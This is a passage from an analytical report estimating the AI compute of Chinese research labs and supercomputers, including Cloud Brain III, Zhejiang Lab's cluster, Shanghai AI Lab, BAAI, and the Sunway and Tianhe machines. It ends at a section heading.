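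Slow approval and construction probably contributed most to the delay, though chip supply may have added to it. Huawei began shipping the 910C in volume only in 2025, when Chinese companies were also competing for it. But the operators of Shenzhen's 14,000P cluster obtained enough Chinese chips at least half a year before Cloud Brain III started, so a shortage can't easily explain the whole delay. The laboratory's addition to the US Entity List in January 2025 is an even weaker explanation, since the machine was already meant to use Huawei's accelerators.

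### Size and chips

The announcements don't give a precision for the 16,000P. It is probably a 16-bit figure, because Gao compared it directly with Cloud Brain II's 1,000P, which is 16-bit. If it is 8-bit instead, the H100 equivalents below would be half as large.

The number of cards can be estimated from Huawei's standard supernode for the 910C, the Atlas 900 A3. People’s Posts and Telecommunications News' *Intelligent Computing Leadership, Computing Power Network Collaboration, and Green, Low-Carbon Development* (2025) gives its speed as 300P. The version that Huawei Cloud (2025) rents to customers has 384 cards, which makes about 0.78P per card:

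$$\frac{10{,}000}{300/384} = 12{,}800 \qquad\qquad \frac{16{,}000}{300/384} = 20{,}480$$

| Machine | Status in late 2026 | Peak at 16 bits | H100e | Cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud Brain II | Running | 1,049P | 1,060 | 4,096 Ascend 910s |
| Cloud Brain III, first part | Trial operation | 10,000P | 10,100 | About 12,800, if 910Cs |
| Cloud Brain III, complete | Planned | 16,000P | 16,200 | About 20,500, if 910Cs |

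The card counts are valid only if the laboratory has kept using the chip it chose in 2023. The October item mentions only "domestic" compute, and Huawei has introduced newer accelerators since 2023. A later phase could use those and need fewer cards.

Cloud Brain III is large for Shenzhen but small nationally. The city's target for all its AI compute in 2025 was 25 EFLOPS at 16 bits, according to 深圳市政府's *深圳市算力基础设施高质量发展行动计划（2024-2025）*, and the finished machine would equal almost two thirds of that. China had 2,185 EFLOPS of 16-bit AI compute at the end of June 2026, according to 今日热点网's *2026算力网发展大会9月即将在京启幕* (2026). The running part of Cloud Brain III equals 0.5 percent of this national total, and the complete machine would equal 0.7 percent.

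### The supernode design

The PanGu-α team had to fit each group of layers into one eight-chip server to use the fastest links. A supernode extends such links across many cabinets, so engineers can divide a layer among more chips with less communication delay.

The benefit is greatest for mixture-of-experts models, a design many large models now use. Each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. If the experts are spread evenly over 384 chips, a given expert has about a 2 percent chance of being in the same eight-chip server as the token. So in an ordinary cluster nearly all of this traffic would cross the slow network, but in a 384-card supernode it stays on the fast links.

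Larger models and longer inputs have increased the need for such designs. In *WAIC 2026“超节点”密集登场 国产AI基础设施迈向系统级竞争时代* (杨, 2026), Dong Longfei, a senior vice president at the chipmaker Moore Threads, says that single jobs now often spread over hundreds or even tens of thousands of cards, and that the cards have to work together however well each performs alone. Moore Threads sells this kind of hardware, but the technical point is sound.

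According to 睿思网, Cloud Brain III uses a "first-of-its-kind" Chinese supernode architecture that overcomes the bottleneck in moving data. The "first-of-its-kind" claim is hard to accept without more detail, because Huawei exhibited its Atlas 900 A3 supernode in the summer of 2025, and a year later almost every major computing vendor at Shanghai's World Artificial Intelligence Conference showed one, according to China Daily's *Supernodes emerging as new standard for computing power* (2026). The laboratory may mean that a particular feature of its design is new, or that it planned the machine before these products existed.

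If Cloud Brain III consists of 384-card supernodes, the running part has about 33 of them, and the slower network between supernodes is still a bottleneck for a training run on the whole machine. Larger supernodes would reduce the traffic on that network. Huawei Cloud said in September 2025 that it would enlarge its own supernodes from 384 cards to 8,192, and two and a half of those would hold as many cards as the complete Cloud Brain III. Cloud Brain III's launch announcement didn't include a training speed, which would show how well the laboratory's design works.

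The laboratory is also trying to influence how others build supernodes. In July 2026, it and the Global Computing Consortium, an industry group, published a white paper that defines "supernode" and collects examples. More than 30 organizations contributed, including Huawei, Baidu, China Telecom and Tsinghua University, according to China Science Daily's *算力网系列白皮书之《超节点定义与实践白皮书》发布* (2026).

### The IO500 storage record

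Cloud Brain III first appeared in an international ranking for its storage. On June 24, 2026, almost four months before trial operation began, it ranked first on the IO500 with a score of 603,334, according to 科技日报's *603334分，斩获双料第一* (2026). Its storage units connect solid-state drives to the network through dedicated data processors, so data can bypass a server's main processor. Each unit can move up to 500GB per second. The system can manage 512 nodes in one cluster and move more than 100TB per second.

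The IO500 score combines the speed of reading and writing data with the speed of handling files, such as creating, finding and deleting them:

$$\text{score} = \sqrt{\text{bandwidth (GiB/s)} \times \text{file operations (thousands per second)}}$$

A score of 603,334 would have required almost 4 billion file operations per second even if the system had averaged 100TB per second throughout the bandwidth tests, and more at a lower bandwidth. Much of the record score must therefore come from handling files very quickly. This speed is useful for scientific data and for collections of millions of small images. It helps less with training language models, which usually uses text packed into a modest number of large files.

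Training needs good storage for checkpoints, the saved copies from which a run restarts after a breakdown. A typical checkpoint takes about 14 bytes per parameter, or 14TB for a model with a trillion parameters. Storage that wrote 1TB per second would save it in 14 seconds. If the run stopped to save every half hour, it would lose less than 1 percent of its time. Storage a hundred times faster could avoid almost all of that loss, and engineers could save more often and repeat less work after a breakdown. These benefits are small compared with the difference between 30 and 50 percent utilization.

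The result is good evidence that storage won't limit training on Cloud Brain III. But like Cloud Brain II's first place in 2020, it doesn't show how fast or how reliably the accelerators can train.

The IO500 also ranks production systems, which are in regular service, separately from research systems. Cloud Brain III led the overall and research lists. The research category fits Cloud Brain III because it had not yet opened to users. Storage made by Sugon led both production lists, one for systems of any size and one for tests with ten nodes, according to 凤凰网科技's *从WAIC“镇馆之宝”，看国产算力“全精度十万卡时代”* (2026).

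### Purposes and users

According to 睿思网, Cloud Brain III's main purposes are to train Chinese large models and to support the use of AI in scientific fields such as biology or materials research. CLS also lists research on models with a trillion parameters. Such models are about five times the size of PanGu-α, the laboratory's largest known language model, though companies have already released open models of that size.

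The original plan, as described in Huanqiu's 2023 article, was for a platform that handled both AI and high-precision computing, which would have made it partly a conventional supercomputer. Huawei designs its Ascend accelerators for low-precision arithmetic, so serious FP64 work would probably need other processors. The more recent announcements give a single speed and no separate FP64 figure. The laboratory may have reduced the high-precision part of the project or left it for a later phase.

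The October item doesn't name any users or models. One possible internal user is the translation platform Pengcheng Silk Road. According to China Science Daily's *鹏城实验室成果亮相2026国际电信联盟全球峰会* (2026), the platform has its own text and speech models, and the laboratory demonstrated it in Geneva in July 2026. The article doesn't link the platform to any particular machine. Cloud Brain II served Huawei and Baidu as well as the laboratory, and outside groups may well train on Cloud Brain III too. Large companies now have less reason to, because many have bigger clusters of their own.

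### China Computing Net

Cloud Brain III is also meant to be a core node of China Computing Net (中国算力网, or C2NET), the grid through which the laboratory wants computing centers to share capacity. The laboratory announced the network's research plan in May 2022 and opened the first phase in June. That phase had Cloud Brain as its core node and connected more than 20 public AI computing centers, with 2,300P in total, according to 今日热点网. Cloud Brain II's 1,000P would have been over 40 percent of that.

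About a third of China's AI compute is in the western provinces, far from most of the companies and universities that need it. Through the grid, a user could find a center with free accelerators of the right type, send the data there and get the results back.

This works well for many separate jobs but poorly for one large training run, because the copies of the model have to combine their updates after every step. For PanGu-α's 207 billion parameters, one set of updates at 16 bits is about 414GB. Sending it between two cities over a 100-gigabit line would take 33 seconds, so the transfers alone would take 100 days over the model's 260,000 scheduled steps. Faster lines and methods that combine updates less often can reduce the delay. Still, the relevant figure for the largest model that Peng Cheng Laboratory can train is the 10,000P in Cloud Brain III, not C2NET's total capacity.

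C2NET has grown from a research project into part of national policy. In December 2023 five central agencies called for a national computing network, and in April 2026 the Politburo listed computing alongside the electricity and water networks as infrastructure to develop. The science ministry supports a related network, the supercomputing internet, built around the national supercomputing centers. Peng Cheng Laboratory has looked for partners with customers of their own. It set up a joint laboratory with China Telecom's cloud business in April 2025, according to Tianyi Cloud's *中国电信天翼云携手鹏城实验室成立算力网实验室助推科技强国建设* (2025).

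In July 2026 remarks carried by Webull, a stock-trading platform, Gao said the first of the network's three stages, gathering the country's computing resources, was 70 percent complete. Gao meant that 70 percent of those resources were in a single database, updated in real time, that the National Data Administration uses.

If the 70 percent applies to AI compute, the database covers about 1,500 EFLOPS, roughly 150 times what Cloud Brain III now has running. The laboratory can't necessarily assign work to the machines listed, though. The core node supplied a large part of the network's compute in 2022, but Cloud Brain III can supply less than 1 percent. Its importance to the network will therefore depend mainly on the laboratory's scheduling software and technical standards.

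## Zhejiang Lab, Shanghai AI Laboratory and BAAI

Zhejiang Lab (之江实验室) in Hangzhou led the construction of a cluster of about 10,000 accelerators, but it doesn't appear to have published the cluster's speed or a total for all its compute. This makes its compute harder to measure than that of Peng Cheng Laboratory, which announces the speed of its large machines. Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) are better known for their models than for their computers.

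### Zhejiang Lab's founders and funding

Zhejiang's provincial government founded Zhejiang Lab in Hangzhou in August 2017. The founding notice, *关于成立之江实验室的通知* (2017), describes a mixed-ownership institution funded jointly by the province, Zhejiang University and Alibaba, the internet and cloud company based in the same city. The university and Alibaba were to be its "dual cores", and other universities and companies would join around them.

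The province probably supplied most of the money. The lab's recruitment notice, *之江实验室 2020校园招聘公告*, lists a special allocation from the province of 10 billion yuan (about $1.4 billion).

The allocation had to cover more than computers. The lab was also building a campus of more than 1,300 mu (87 hectares), and by 2023 it had 2,200 employees. Huawei's Ascend 910B sold for around 120,000 yuan in 2024, so 10,000 of them would have cost 1.2 billion yuan, or 12 percent of the allocation, not counting servers, networking and a building. The lab could probably afford one cluster of that size with the allocation, but probably not several.

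Alibaba's current role in the lab is less clear than its role at the founding. In July 2023 the province appointed Wang Jian, the founder of Alibaba's cloud business, as the lab's director. Yicai Global's report on the appointment described the lab as sponsored by the province and co-organized by Zhejiang University, and did not list Alibaba as a sponsor. Alibaba's promised contribution in the founding notice was money, not computers, so the company's computers shouldn't count toward the lab's holdings.

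That same month, the lab replaced its 32 research centers with eight. Each of the old centers had its own projects, budget and staff, and managers had found it hard to assemble a team across them. The lab also set up four teams for its largest tasks: computing clusters, data, science models and satellites. Science and Technology Daily's *改革进行时丨之江实验室的“二次创业”* (2026) calls the reorganization the lab's "second founding".

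### The cluster in Zhejiang

Science and Technology Daily reported in November 2026 that Zhejiang Lab's computing team had led the construction of the first "ten-thousand-card" cluster at the Zhejiang New-type Computing Center (浙江新型算力中心), which took 203 days. The cluster therefore counts as installed, although its completion date and the make of its chips don't seem to be public. The lab may have built the cluster for the province and be its main user without owning it.

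The card count still allows a rough estimate. If the cards are no faster than the Ascend 910s in Cloud Brain II, at 256 TFLOPS each, 10,000 of them have a 16-bit peak of 2,560P. A recent cluster in Shenzhen provides a high estimate. Global Times' *Shenzhen powers up new intelligent computing cluster* (2026) puts it at 11,000P and describes it as "10,000-card level". Reaching that speed would take about 14,000 Ascend 910Cs, so the phrase indicates a general size rather than an exact count.

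The Zhejiang cluster's peak is therefore probably between 2,600P and 11,000P, or about 2,600 to 11,100 H100e. The peak could be higher if the cluster uses newer chips. The cluster may be a quarter the size of the part of Cloud Brain III now running, or it may be larger.

China had 42 clusters of this class at the end of 2025, according to *中国已建成智算规模约159万PFlops 位居全球第二* (赵, 2026). Even at the high end of the range, Zhejiang Lab's cluster would account for no more than about 0.5 percent of the country's AI compute in mid-2026.

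Before it built this cluster, the lab had worked with large computers, some of which it did not own. In 2021 its researchers shared the Gordon Bell Prize, a leading award in supercomputing, for simulating a quantum circuit on a Sunway supercomputer that belonged to others. A year later the lab presented an "intelligent computing digital reactor", which 浙江日报 (2022) described as a way to schedule work across computers with different processors and software. The reactor was mainly a way to use scattered machines, so one can infer little from its reach about how many the lab owned.

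### Training on several makes of accelerator

Owners of Chinese clusters have often bought accelerators in batches from whichever maker could deliver. Each make has its own software and normally works as a separate cluster. Zhejiang Lab developed the Nanhu Computing Framework to train one model on several makes at once. China Daily (2025) names only Zhejiang Lab as the framework's developer in a list of award-winning technologies.

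Dividing the work is difficult because cards of different makes differ in both speed and memory. Engineers often split a model's layers among cards in a pipeline, which runs only as fast as its slowest stage. *MemX* (2026), a paper on this problem, compares cards from two unnamed makers, X and Y. X's card is rated only 1.17 times as fast as Y's (about 300 TFLOPS against 256), but in real training it is about 1.9 times as fast, partly because its software is more mature.

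For a model with 32 layers, the ideal split is therefore 21 layers for X and 11 for Y. But X has half as much memory and can hold only 8 layers, which leaves 24 for Y. If Y needs one unit of time per layer, the two splits compare as follows:

$$\text{ideal: } \max\left(\frac{21}{1.9},\ 11\right) \approx 11 \qquad\qquad \text{limited by memory: } \max\left(\frac{8}{1.9},\ 24\right) = 24$$

The pipeline runs at less than half its ideal speed, and X is idle more than 80 percent of the time. Two Y cards with 16 layers each would finish sooner. Adding faster cards to a cluster can therefore slow a training run if the software divides the model badly.

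Exchanging data between different makers' accelerators is a separate problem, because each chipmaker writes the communication library that combines the accelerators' updates only for its own hardware. *HetCCL* (2026), a paper on a library for mixed clusters, identifies three obstacles: moving data efficiently between different kinds of devices, adding up the updates on hardware that is programmed differently, and representing a network whose parts don't match.

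Nanhu addresses both problems. According to the World Internet Conference, an international organization based in Beijing, the framework assigns unequal numbers of layers to different makes of accelerator. It uses ordinary processors to search for a good split, which leaves the accelerators free for training. The search reduces the resources needed for tuning by more than 90 percent. Nanhu's communication library lets network hardware read an accelerator's memory directly, even when the receiving accelerator is a different make. It also performs all-to-all exchanges, which mixture-of-experts models need, at 1.85 times the bandwidth of traditional libraries.

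The World Internet Conference also says Nanhu keeps 10,000-GPU clusters available 97 percent of the time and achieves an effective training time of 98.1 percent. The second figure would exceed the industry ministry's target of 95 percent, but the ministry wanted that rate sustained for at least 30 days, and the Conference doesn't say how long the run lasted. The Conference is also not a disinterested source, because Zhejiang Lab was one of its founders, along with Alibaba, Tencent and others.

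Its statement that developers have trained trillion-parameter models on Nanhu is also hard to assess without the models' names. Zhejiang Lab's largest known model is about a quarter that size. The trillion-parameter models may belong to partners, or the training runs may have been short tests of the software.

### Science models and their users

That largest model, the 021 Science Foundation Model, has 236 billion parameters. Science and Technology Daily reported that the lab trained it from scratch to work across scientific fields. The lab doesn't seem to have published the number of training tokens, and the newspaper doesn't connect the model to the new cluster.

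The cluster would have been large enough to train the model. If the model uses every parameter for every token, training on a trillion tokens takes about 1.4 × 10²⁴ operations. At 40 percent utilization, that would take 16 days on the low estimate of the cluster's speed and four days on the high estimate. A mixture-of-experts model of the same size would need far less time.

Many of the lab's other models are smaller or build on others' work. It built versions of GeoGPT, a language model for geoscience, on Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen. It developed OneAstronomy in a project with the National Astronomical Observatories. It trained Genos, a human genome model with around 10 billion parameters, with a research institute of the genetics company BGI. In slides on its earth and space center (2026), Zhejiang Lab argues that such fields need models trained directly on spectra, light curves and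 other measurements, since most of what scientists know about them isn't in text.

Several of these models came out of "seed classes", in which a group of young researchers spends between 45 days and six months training one model. The lab provides the computing time, data and mentors. It has run 35 classes for more than 1,600 people, and over 30 outside organizations have taken part. A cluster that serves many such groups may be well used even if it never runs one job across all its cards.

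### The Three-Body satellites

The lab also leads the Three-Body Computing Constellation, a group of satellites that run AI models in orbit. The first 12 launched on May 14, 2025, and 17 were in orbit by November 2026. The lab supplies models and coordinates the partners. It neither makes nor owns the satellites, according to Zhejiang Online's *把AI送入近地轨道，让算力在星辰间流转* (2026).

Less than a tenth of the useful data that conventional satellites collect reaches the ground, because radio links and ground stations are limited. An onboard model can discard cloudy images and reschedule the shot, or send results rather than raw data. Two satellites that detect gamma-ray bursts now transmit tens of kilobytes a day instead of hundreds of megabytes. In November 2025 the constellation spotted a fire in northwestern China during routine imaging, according to China Youth Daily's *三体计算星座：让算力乘着卫星上天* (2026).

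This work needs little compute. The fastest of the first 12 satellites performs 744 trillion operations per second (TOPS), so together they reach at most

$$12 \times 744\ \text{TOPS} = 8{,}928\ \text{TOPS} \approx 8.9\ \text{POPS}$$

where one POPS is 1,000 TOPS. The precision isn't stated, but makers of small AI chips normally quote TOPS at INT8. An H100 reaches 1,979 TOPS at that precision, so the 12 satellites together equal about four and a half H100s. A single ordinary server with eight H100s is faster. The table assumes that the ground machines run twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16.

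| System | Status | Peak at 8 bits | Equivalent in H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 12 satellites | In orbit | At most 8.9 POPS | 4.5 |
| One Huawei 384-card supernode | On sale | About 600 POPS | 300 |
| Full constellation of 1,000 satellites | Planned for about 2032 | 1,000 POPS | 505 |
| Shenzhen's 11,000P cluster | Running | About 22,000 POPS | 11,100 |

The ground cluster is about 2,500 times as fast as the 12 satellites, and even the complete constellation would have less than a twentieth of the cluster's speed. The constellation is therefore irrelevant to training large models, even if its compute is the largest in space, as Science and Technology Daily says. The satellites would also be slow to exchange updates, like computing centers in different cities.

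The satellites may be more useful as a test of Chinese hardware. One of two launched in July 2026 carries a processor from MetaX, a Shanghai GPU maker. In Zhejiang Online's *双星发射！三体计算星座加速组网* (2026), a supplier involved in the project called the launch a key step for China's AI chip industry. Radiation and heat make it hard to run a chip in orbit, but success there doesn't show how well thousands of chips would work together on the ground.

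### Shanghai AI Laboratory

Shanghai AI Laboratory has released larger models than Zhejiang Lab, and more is known about its machines. In 2024, its researchers published a study of two clusters used to develop language models, with a total of 4,704 Nvidia A100s. Their combined peak is about 1,470P, or 1,480 H100e, somewhat more than Cloud Brain II's. On one of the clusters, pretraining accounted for about 3 percent of jobs but 94 percent of GPU time. The data are from 2023, and the laboratory may have added a good deal of compute since.

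Shanghai AI Laboratory's recent work is the Intern-S series of science models, which handle both text and images. Intern-S1, released in July 2025, has 241 billion parameters and uses about 28 billion of them for each token. The laboratory started from Alibaba's Qwen3 language model, added its own image encoder and continued training on 5 trillion tokens. More than 2.5 trillion of those tokens were scientific data, according to *Intern-S1* (2025).

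Starting from Qwen3 saved most of the compute. The additional training took at most 8.4 × 10²³ operations, whereas Alibaba had used roughly 48 × 10²³ to train the original model, almost six times as much. At 40 percent utilization, the laboratory's clusters from 2023 could have done the additional training in about two and a half weeks. It therefore wouldn't have needed to rent any machines, though this doesn't establish which ones it used.

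In February 2026 the laboratory released Intern-S1-Pro, a trillion-parameter model that *Intern-S1-Pro* (2026) describes as the first science model of its kind at that size. The model has 512 experts but uses only eight for each token, so about 22 billion parameters are active at a time, according to the Shanghai government's *Shanghai AI Lab open-sources trillion-parameter science AI model* (2026). Qwen3 also uses eight experts at a time, out of 128, and has the same 22 billion active parameters. Intern-S1-Pro was therefore probably made by enlarging Intern-S1 rather than trained from scratch.

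Memory is the main requirement for training the trillion-parameter model. Training needs around 16 bytes per parameter, or 16TB in all, which 200 accelerators with 80GB each could just hold. In practice, engineers would use more to leave room for intermediate results and finish sooner. The amount of computation is modest, at about 1.3 × 10²³ operations per trillion tokens, less than half of what GPT-3 needed in total. The laboratory has already moved on to Intern-S2, which appears on Tsinghua University's *Intern-S Series* page.

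### BAAI

BAAI, founded in Beijing in 2018, has relied on other organizations' machines for some of its largest projects. In 2021 it announced WuDao 2.0, a mixture-of-experts model with 1.75 trillion parameters, and said it had been trained on a Chinese supercomputer. BAAI also has its own computing platform, Jiuding, but doesn't appear to publish its current size. Beijing's public AI platform would be an obvious place to rent more computing power. The Beijing government's *Beijing's Largest Single Intelligent Computing Cluster Unveiled* (2025) says that platform is meant for models with a trillion parameters, but there is no evidence that BAAI has trained on it.

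BAAI's best-documented training run of recent years produced Tele-FLM, a 52-billion-parameter language model that it released with China Telecom's AI institute in 2024. The partners trained it on 2 trillion tokens over about two months, using 896 Nvidia A800s, a version of the A100 made for the Chinese market with slower links between chips. The A800s amount to only 280 H100e. It is unclear which partner, if either, owned them.

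Its more recent Emu3.5, from October 2025, has 34 billion parameters and was trained on more than 10 trillion tokens, many of them from video. This took at least 20 × 10²³ operations, slightly more than training Pengcheng Mind on its first 1.5 trillion tokens. That is a large run for an institute without a well-known computer. The US had added BAAI to its Entity List seven months earlier, but a listing doesn't stop an institute from using chips already in China.

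BAAI has also trained a model on a mixed cluster. In April 2024, a year and a half before Zhejiang Lab's award for Nanhu, it trained the 70-billion-parameter Aquila2 on a combination of Nvidia chips and chips from Iluvatar, a Shanghai company. Some of Nanhu's methods may well be new, but training across different makes of chip had already been done.

### How much hardware the models needed

The number of operations in a training run can be used to estimate the cluster size needed to finish it in a given time. The table assumes 60 days at 40 percent utilization and includes Peng Cheng Laboratory's model for comparison.

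| Model | Laboratory | Parameters used per token | Tokens | Operations (10²³) | H100e needed for 60 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tele-FLM | BAAI, with China Telecom | 52 billion | 2 trillion | 6.2 | 300 |
| Intern-S1, continued training only | Shanghai AI Laboratory | 28 billion | 5 trillion | 8.4 | 410 |
| Emu3.5 | BAAI | 34 billion | 10 trillion | 20 | 1,000 |
| Pengcheng Mind | Peng Cheng Laboratory | 201 billion | 1.5 trillion | 18 | 880 |

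The estimate of 300 H100e for Tele-FLM is close to the 280 that BAAI and China Telecom used. None of the runs needed more than about 1,000 H100e, so even the low estimate for Zhejiang's cluster would have been enough for any of them. An institute can rent that much compute for two months, or borrow it from a partner, without owning a large machine.

The table leaves out failed runs, small experiments and the reinforcement learning that follows pretraining, which together can take more compute than the final run. An institute that rents has to pay for these too, and it may have to wait for an available cluster each time. Intern-S1's figure is also low partly because Alibaba published Qwen3. Without an open model to start from, Shanghai AI Laboratory would have needed about 2,300 H100e for 60 days just to reproduce Qwen3's training, more than the two clusters it had described could supply in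 that time.

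## The Sunway and Tianhe supercomputers

The large machines in Wuxi, Tianjin and Guangzhou are designed mainly for simulation, so they use processors that are fast at FP64. One of the newer machines also has a fast 16-bit mode, which in theory gives it more than five times the AI compute of Cloud Brain II.

### The Sunway machines

Sunway TaihuLight opened at the Wuxi center in 2016 and led the TOP500 for two years. Unlike Tianhe-2, the previous leader, it used only Chinese processors. Dongarra lists 40,960 of these SW26010 processors and gives official figures of 125.4 PFLOPS for their combined FP64 peak and 93 PFLOPS for measured Linpack speed. The SW26010 has no fast 16-bit mode, so the whole machine provides at most about 130 H100e for AI.

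TaihuLight's successor, called the new-generation Sunway, has no official speed. Foreign analysts call it OceanLight and usually place it at the Wuxi center, though some accounts put it in Qingdao. It was running by 2021. *Closing the "Quantum Supremacy" Gap* (2021) reports a quantum-circuit simulation that used 107,520 of its processors. The simulation won Zhejiang Lab's researchers a share of the Gordon Bell Prize. Research papers call the chip the SW26010P, the SW26010-Pro or the SW39000.

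Those papers are the best source for the machine's speed. Guo, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Learning-Enabled Supercritical Flame Simulation at Detailed Chemistry and Real-Fluid Accuracy*, describe 102,400 processors, each with a peak of 13.824 TFLOPS in FP64 and 55.296 in FP16:

$$102{,}400 \times 13.824\ \text{TFLOPS} \approx 1{,}416\ \text{PFLOPS (FP64)}$$

$$102{,}400 \times 55.296\ \text{TFLOPS} \approx 5{,}662\ \text{PFLOPS (FP16)}$$

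With the 107,520 processors of the 2021 simulation, both totals would be 5 percent higher.

The chip's design supports these figures. Each processor has 384 computing cores, and each core works on 512 bits at a time, enough for eight FP64 numbers. Multiplying and adding all eight in one clock cycle makes 16 operations, so 384 cores at 2.25 GHz reach exactly 13.824 TFLOPS. The same 512 bits hold four times as many FP16 numbers, which is why FP16 is four times as fast. *TensorMD* (2023), a paper on simulating atoms, gives a clock speed of 2.15 GHz, which would lower the peak by about 4 percent.

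The new Sunway therefore equals about 21,100 H100s in FP64 but only 5,700 in FP16.

### The Tianhe machines

Much less is known about the two newer Tianhe machines. Their official descriptions give few numbers, and foreign analysts disagree about whether they are separate machines.

The Tianjin center's machine is usually called Tianhe-3. It was due in 2019, and outsiders expected it to combine Phytium processors with Matrix accelerators and reach a peak of 1.7 EFLOPS, according to Tom's Hardware's *China uses mysterious homegrown chips for new Tianhe Xingyi supercomputer*. Researchers had already tested AI workloads on a prototype with earlier chips of both types. Its 64-core Phytium processor had an FP64 peak of only 0.61 TFLOPS, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese Exascale Supercomputer Prototype Tested with AI Workloads*. In June 2026, Science and Technology Daily reported that the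 center was describing its "new-generation Tianhe" as an exascale machine in service. The center is therefore claiming at least 1 EFLOPS, presumably in FP64, but it has not published an exact speed.

The Guangzhou center unveiled Tianhe Xingyi on December 6, 2023. It expected the system to meet demand for scientific computing, data analysis and the training of large AI models, according to China Daily's *New-generation supercomputer unveiled* (2023). Lu Yutong, the center's director at the time, later designed LineShine in Shenzhen.

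Xinhua reported that Xingyi's general-purpose CPU power, networking and storage were a multiple of Tianhe-2's. Data Center Dynamics' *China unveils Tianhe Xingyi supercomputer* took this to mean that Xingyi had twice Tianhe-2's performance, which would be about 200 PFLOPS. But general-purpose CPUs supplied less than a tenth of Tianhe-2A's peak performance, and accelerators supplied the rest. Xinhua's comparison does not limit how fast Xingyi's accelerators could be, if it has any.

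The Next Platform, a supercomputing news site, reported a much higher rumored speed for Xingyi of 2.05 EFLOPS at peak and 1.57 EFLOPS on Linpack. It also said the processor was likely the MT-3000, designed by NUDT. That chip has 16 general-purpose cores, 96 control cores and 1,536 accelerator cores, with an FP64 peak of 11.6 TFLOPS, according to 3DTested's *China's secretive Tianhe 3 supercomputer uses homegrown hybrid CPU*. Reaching 2.05 EFLOPS would take about 177,000 MT-3000s, which is large but not implausible, since the new Sunway has over 100,000 processors.

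The Next Platform and *Tianhe-3*, a page on Glenn Lockwood's supercomputing website, treat Tianhe-3 and Xingyi as the same machine, which Lockwood's page places in Guangzhou. Data Center Dynamics treats them as separate. In 2026 the Tianjin center described an exascale Tianhe of its own, which suggests that there are two machines. The two probably share much of their technology. Adding the 1.7 and 2.05 EFLOPS figures would still be risky, because both could come from rumors about a single machine.

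| Machine | Center and date | Processor | FP64 peak | 16-bit peak | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunway TaihuLight | Wuxi, 2016 | SW26010 | 125 PFLOPS | No fast 16-bit mode | Official |
| New-generation Sunway | Probably Wuxi, by 2021 | SW26010-Pro | About 1,416 PFLOPS | About 5,660 PFLOPS | Calculated from users' papers |
| Tianhe-3 | Tianjin, in service by 2026 | Possibly MT-3000 | "Exascale"; 1,700 PFLOPS by an outside account | Unknown | Official class, outside figure |
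| Tianhe Xingyi | Guangzhou, 2023 | Probably MT-3000 | 2,050 PFLOPS | Unknown | Rumor reported by outsiders |

If the MT-3000 also runs four times as fast at 16 bits as at 64 bits, Xingyi's 16-bit peak would be about 8,200 petaflops, or 8,300 H100 equivalents. This estimate depends on a rumor and an assumption, so the new Sunway's figure is much more reliable.

### How a Sunway processor works

A many-core processor has hundreds of simple cores instead of a few dozen complex ones. The SW26010 in TaihuLight has four groups of 65 cores, and the chip's successor has six. In each group, one core manages the work and the other 64, arranged in an eight-by-eight grid, do most of the arithmetic.

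In an ordinary processor, hardware automatically keeps recently used data close to the cores. On the new Sunway chip, each computing core has 256KB of local memory, and programmers largely decide what goes into it. A typical program copies a block of data from the 16GB main memory of a group of 64 computing cores into their local memories. The cores work on their parts, pass data to one another where necessary and write the results back to main memory.

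Moving data is often the slowest part of a computation. According to *Lifetime-based Optimization for Simulating Quantum Circuits on a New Sunway Supercomputer* (2022), the 64 cores of a group share a connection of 51.2GB per second to main memory but can exchange data with each other at more than 800GB per second. A good program therefore fetches each number from main memory once and passes it between cores as often as possible.

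The six groups together have 307.2GB per second for a processor that can perform 13.8 trillion FP64 operations in that second:

$$\frac{13.824 \times 10^{12}\ \text{operations/s}}{307.2 \times 10^{9}\ \text{bytes/s}} = 45\ \text{operations per byte}$$

An FP64 number takes eight bytes, so the cores have to use each one 360 times to stay busy. Many simulations use each number only a few times. On HPCG, the benchmark closer to real scientific applications, TaihuLight reached 0.37 PFLOPS, or 0.3 percent of its peak.

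The low bandwidth therefore handicaps simulation too, but many simulations divide up easily. A weather model splits the atmosphere into blocks, and each processor exchanges data mainly with the processors that hold neighboring blocks, however many processors there are in total. Scientists can also tolerate low utilization if the machine is large enough. *PWDFT-SW* (2024) reports a simulation of 2.5 million atoms that ran on 35.9 million cores at 5 percent of peak. That is still roughly 64 PFLOPS, more than the peak of most supercomputers.

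Language-model training consists mainly of multiplying large matrices, which reuses each number many times. Relative to its 16-bit speed, the Sunway chip has more memory bandwidth than an H100, but each core's local memory is small. To keep its 16-bit arithmetic units supplied with data, a core working alone would need to hold a block of results about 360 by 360. That block would fill nearly all of the core's 256KB, leaving no room for the data still to be multiplied. Programmers therefore have to coordinate many cores on each multiplication.

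With good programming, the quantum-circuit simulation reached 4.4 EFLOPS in mixed precision, about three quarters of the 16-bit peak, but it consists almost entirely of dense arithmetic. Neural networks also need exponentials and similar functions between the matrix multiplications. Guo and colleagues found that these functions slowed their networks considerably because the chip has no special circuits for computing them.

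Each processor is also slow. Eighteen of them match one H100 in FP16, so a training run has to be divided among many more processors and exchange more data over the network. Each has 96GB of memory, more than an H100's usual 80GB, but the memory is divided among the six groups and is much slower. To generate text for one user, a processor has to read the whole model for each new token. A 7-billion-parameter model takes up 14GB at 16 bits, so one Sunway processor could generate at most 22 tokens per second, compared with about 240 on an H100. Generation speed matters for reinforcement learning because the model generates large amounts of text during training.

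Software is probably a bigger obstacle than memory. Programs written for Nvidia's CUDA don't run on Sunway chips, and even standard scientific software needs extensive changes. OpenFOAM, a widely used program for simulating fluids, couldn't divide its work properly among so many cores, so Guo and colleagues redesigned much of it. *CodegenBench* (2026), a test of how well language models write fast code for unusual processors, includes 20 Sunway tasks and describes public documentation and training data for the chips as scarce, so AI coding assistants have had few examples to learn from.

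A physics group may use the same simulation code for a decade, so a year spent adapting it can be worthwhile. AI developers change their models and training methods every few months and would have to repeat much of the work. The Sunway software has improved, though. *$2^{1296}$ Exponentially Complex Quantum Many-Body Simulation via Scalable Deep Learning Method* (2022) reported great progress, particularly for AI. Liao Xiangke, Tianhe-2's chief designer, told Xinhua in 2023 that getting applications to run had always been a challenge for Chinese supercomputing.

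### BaGuaLu

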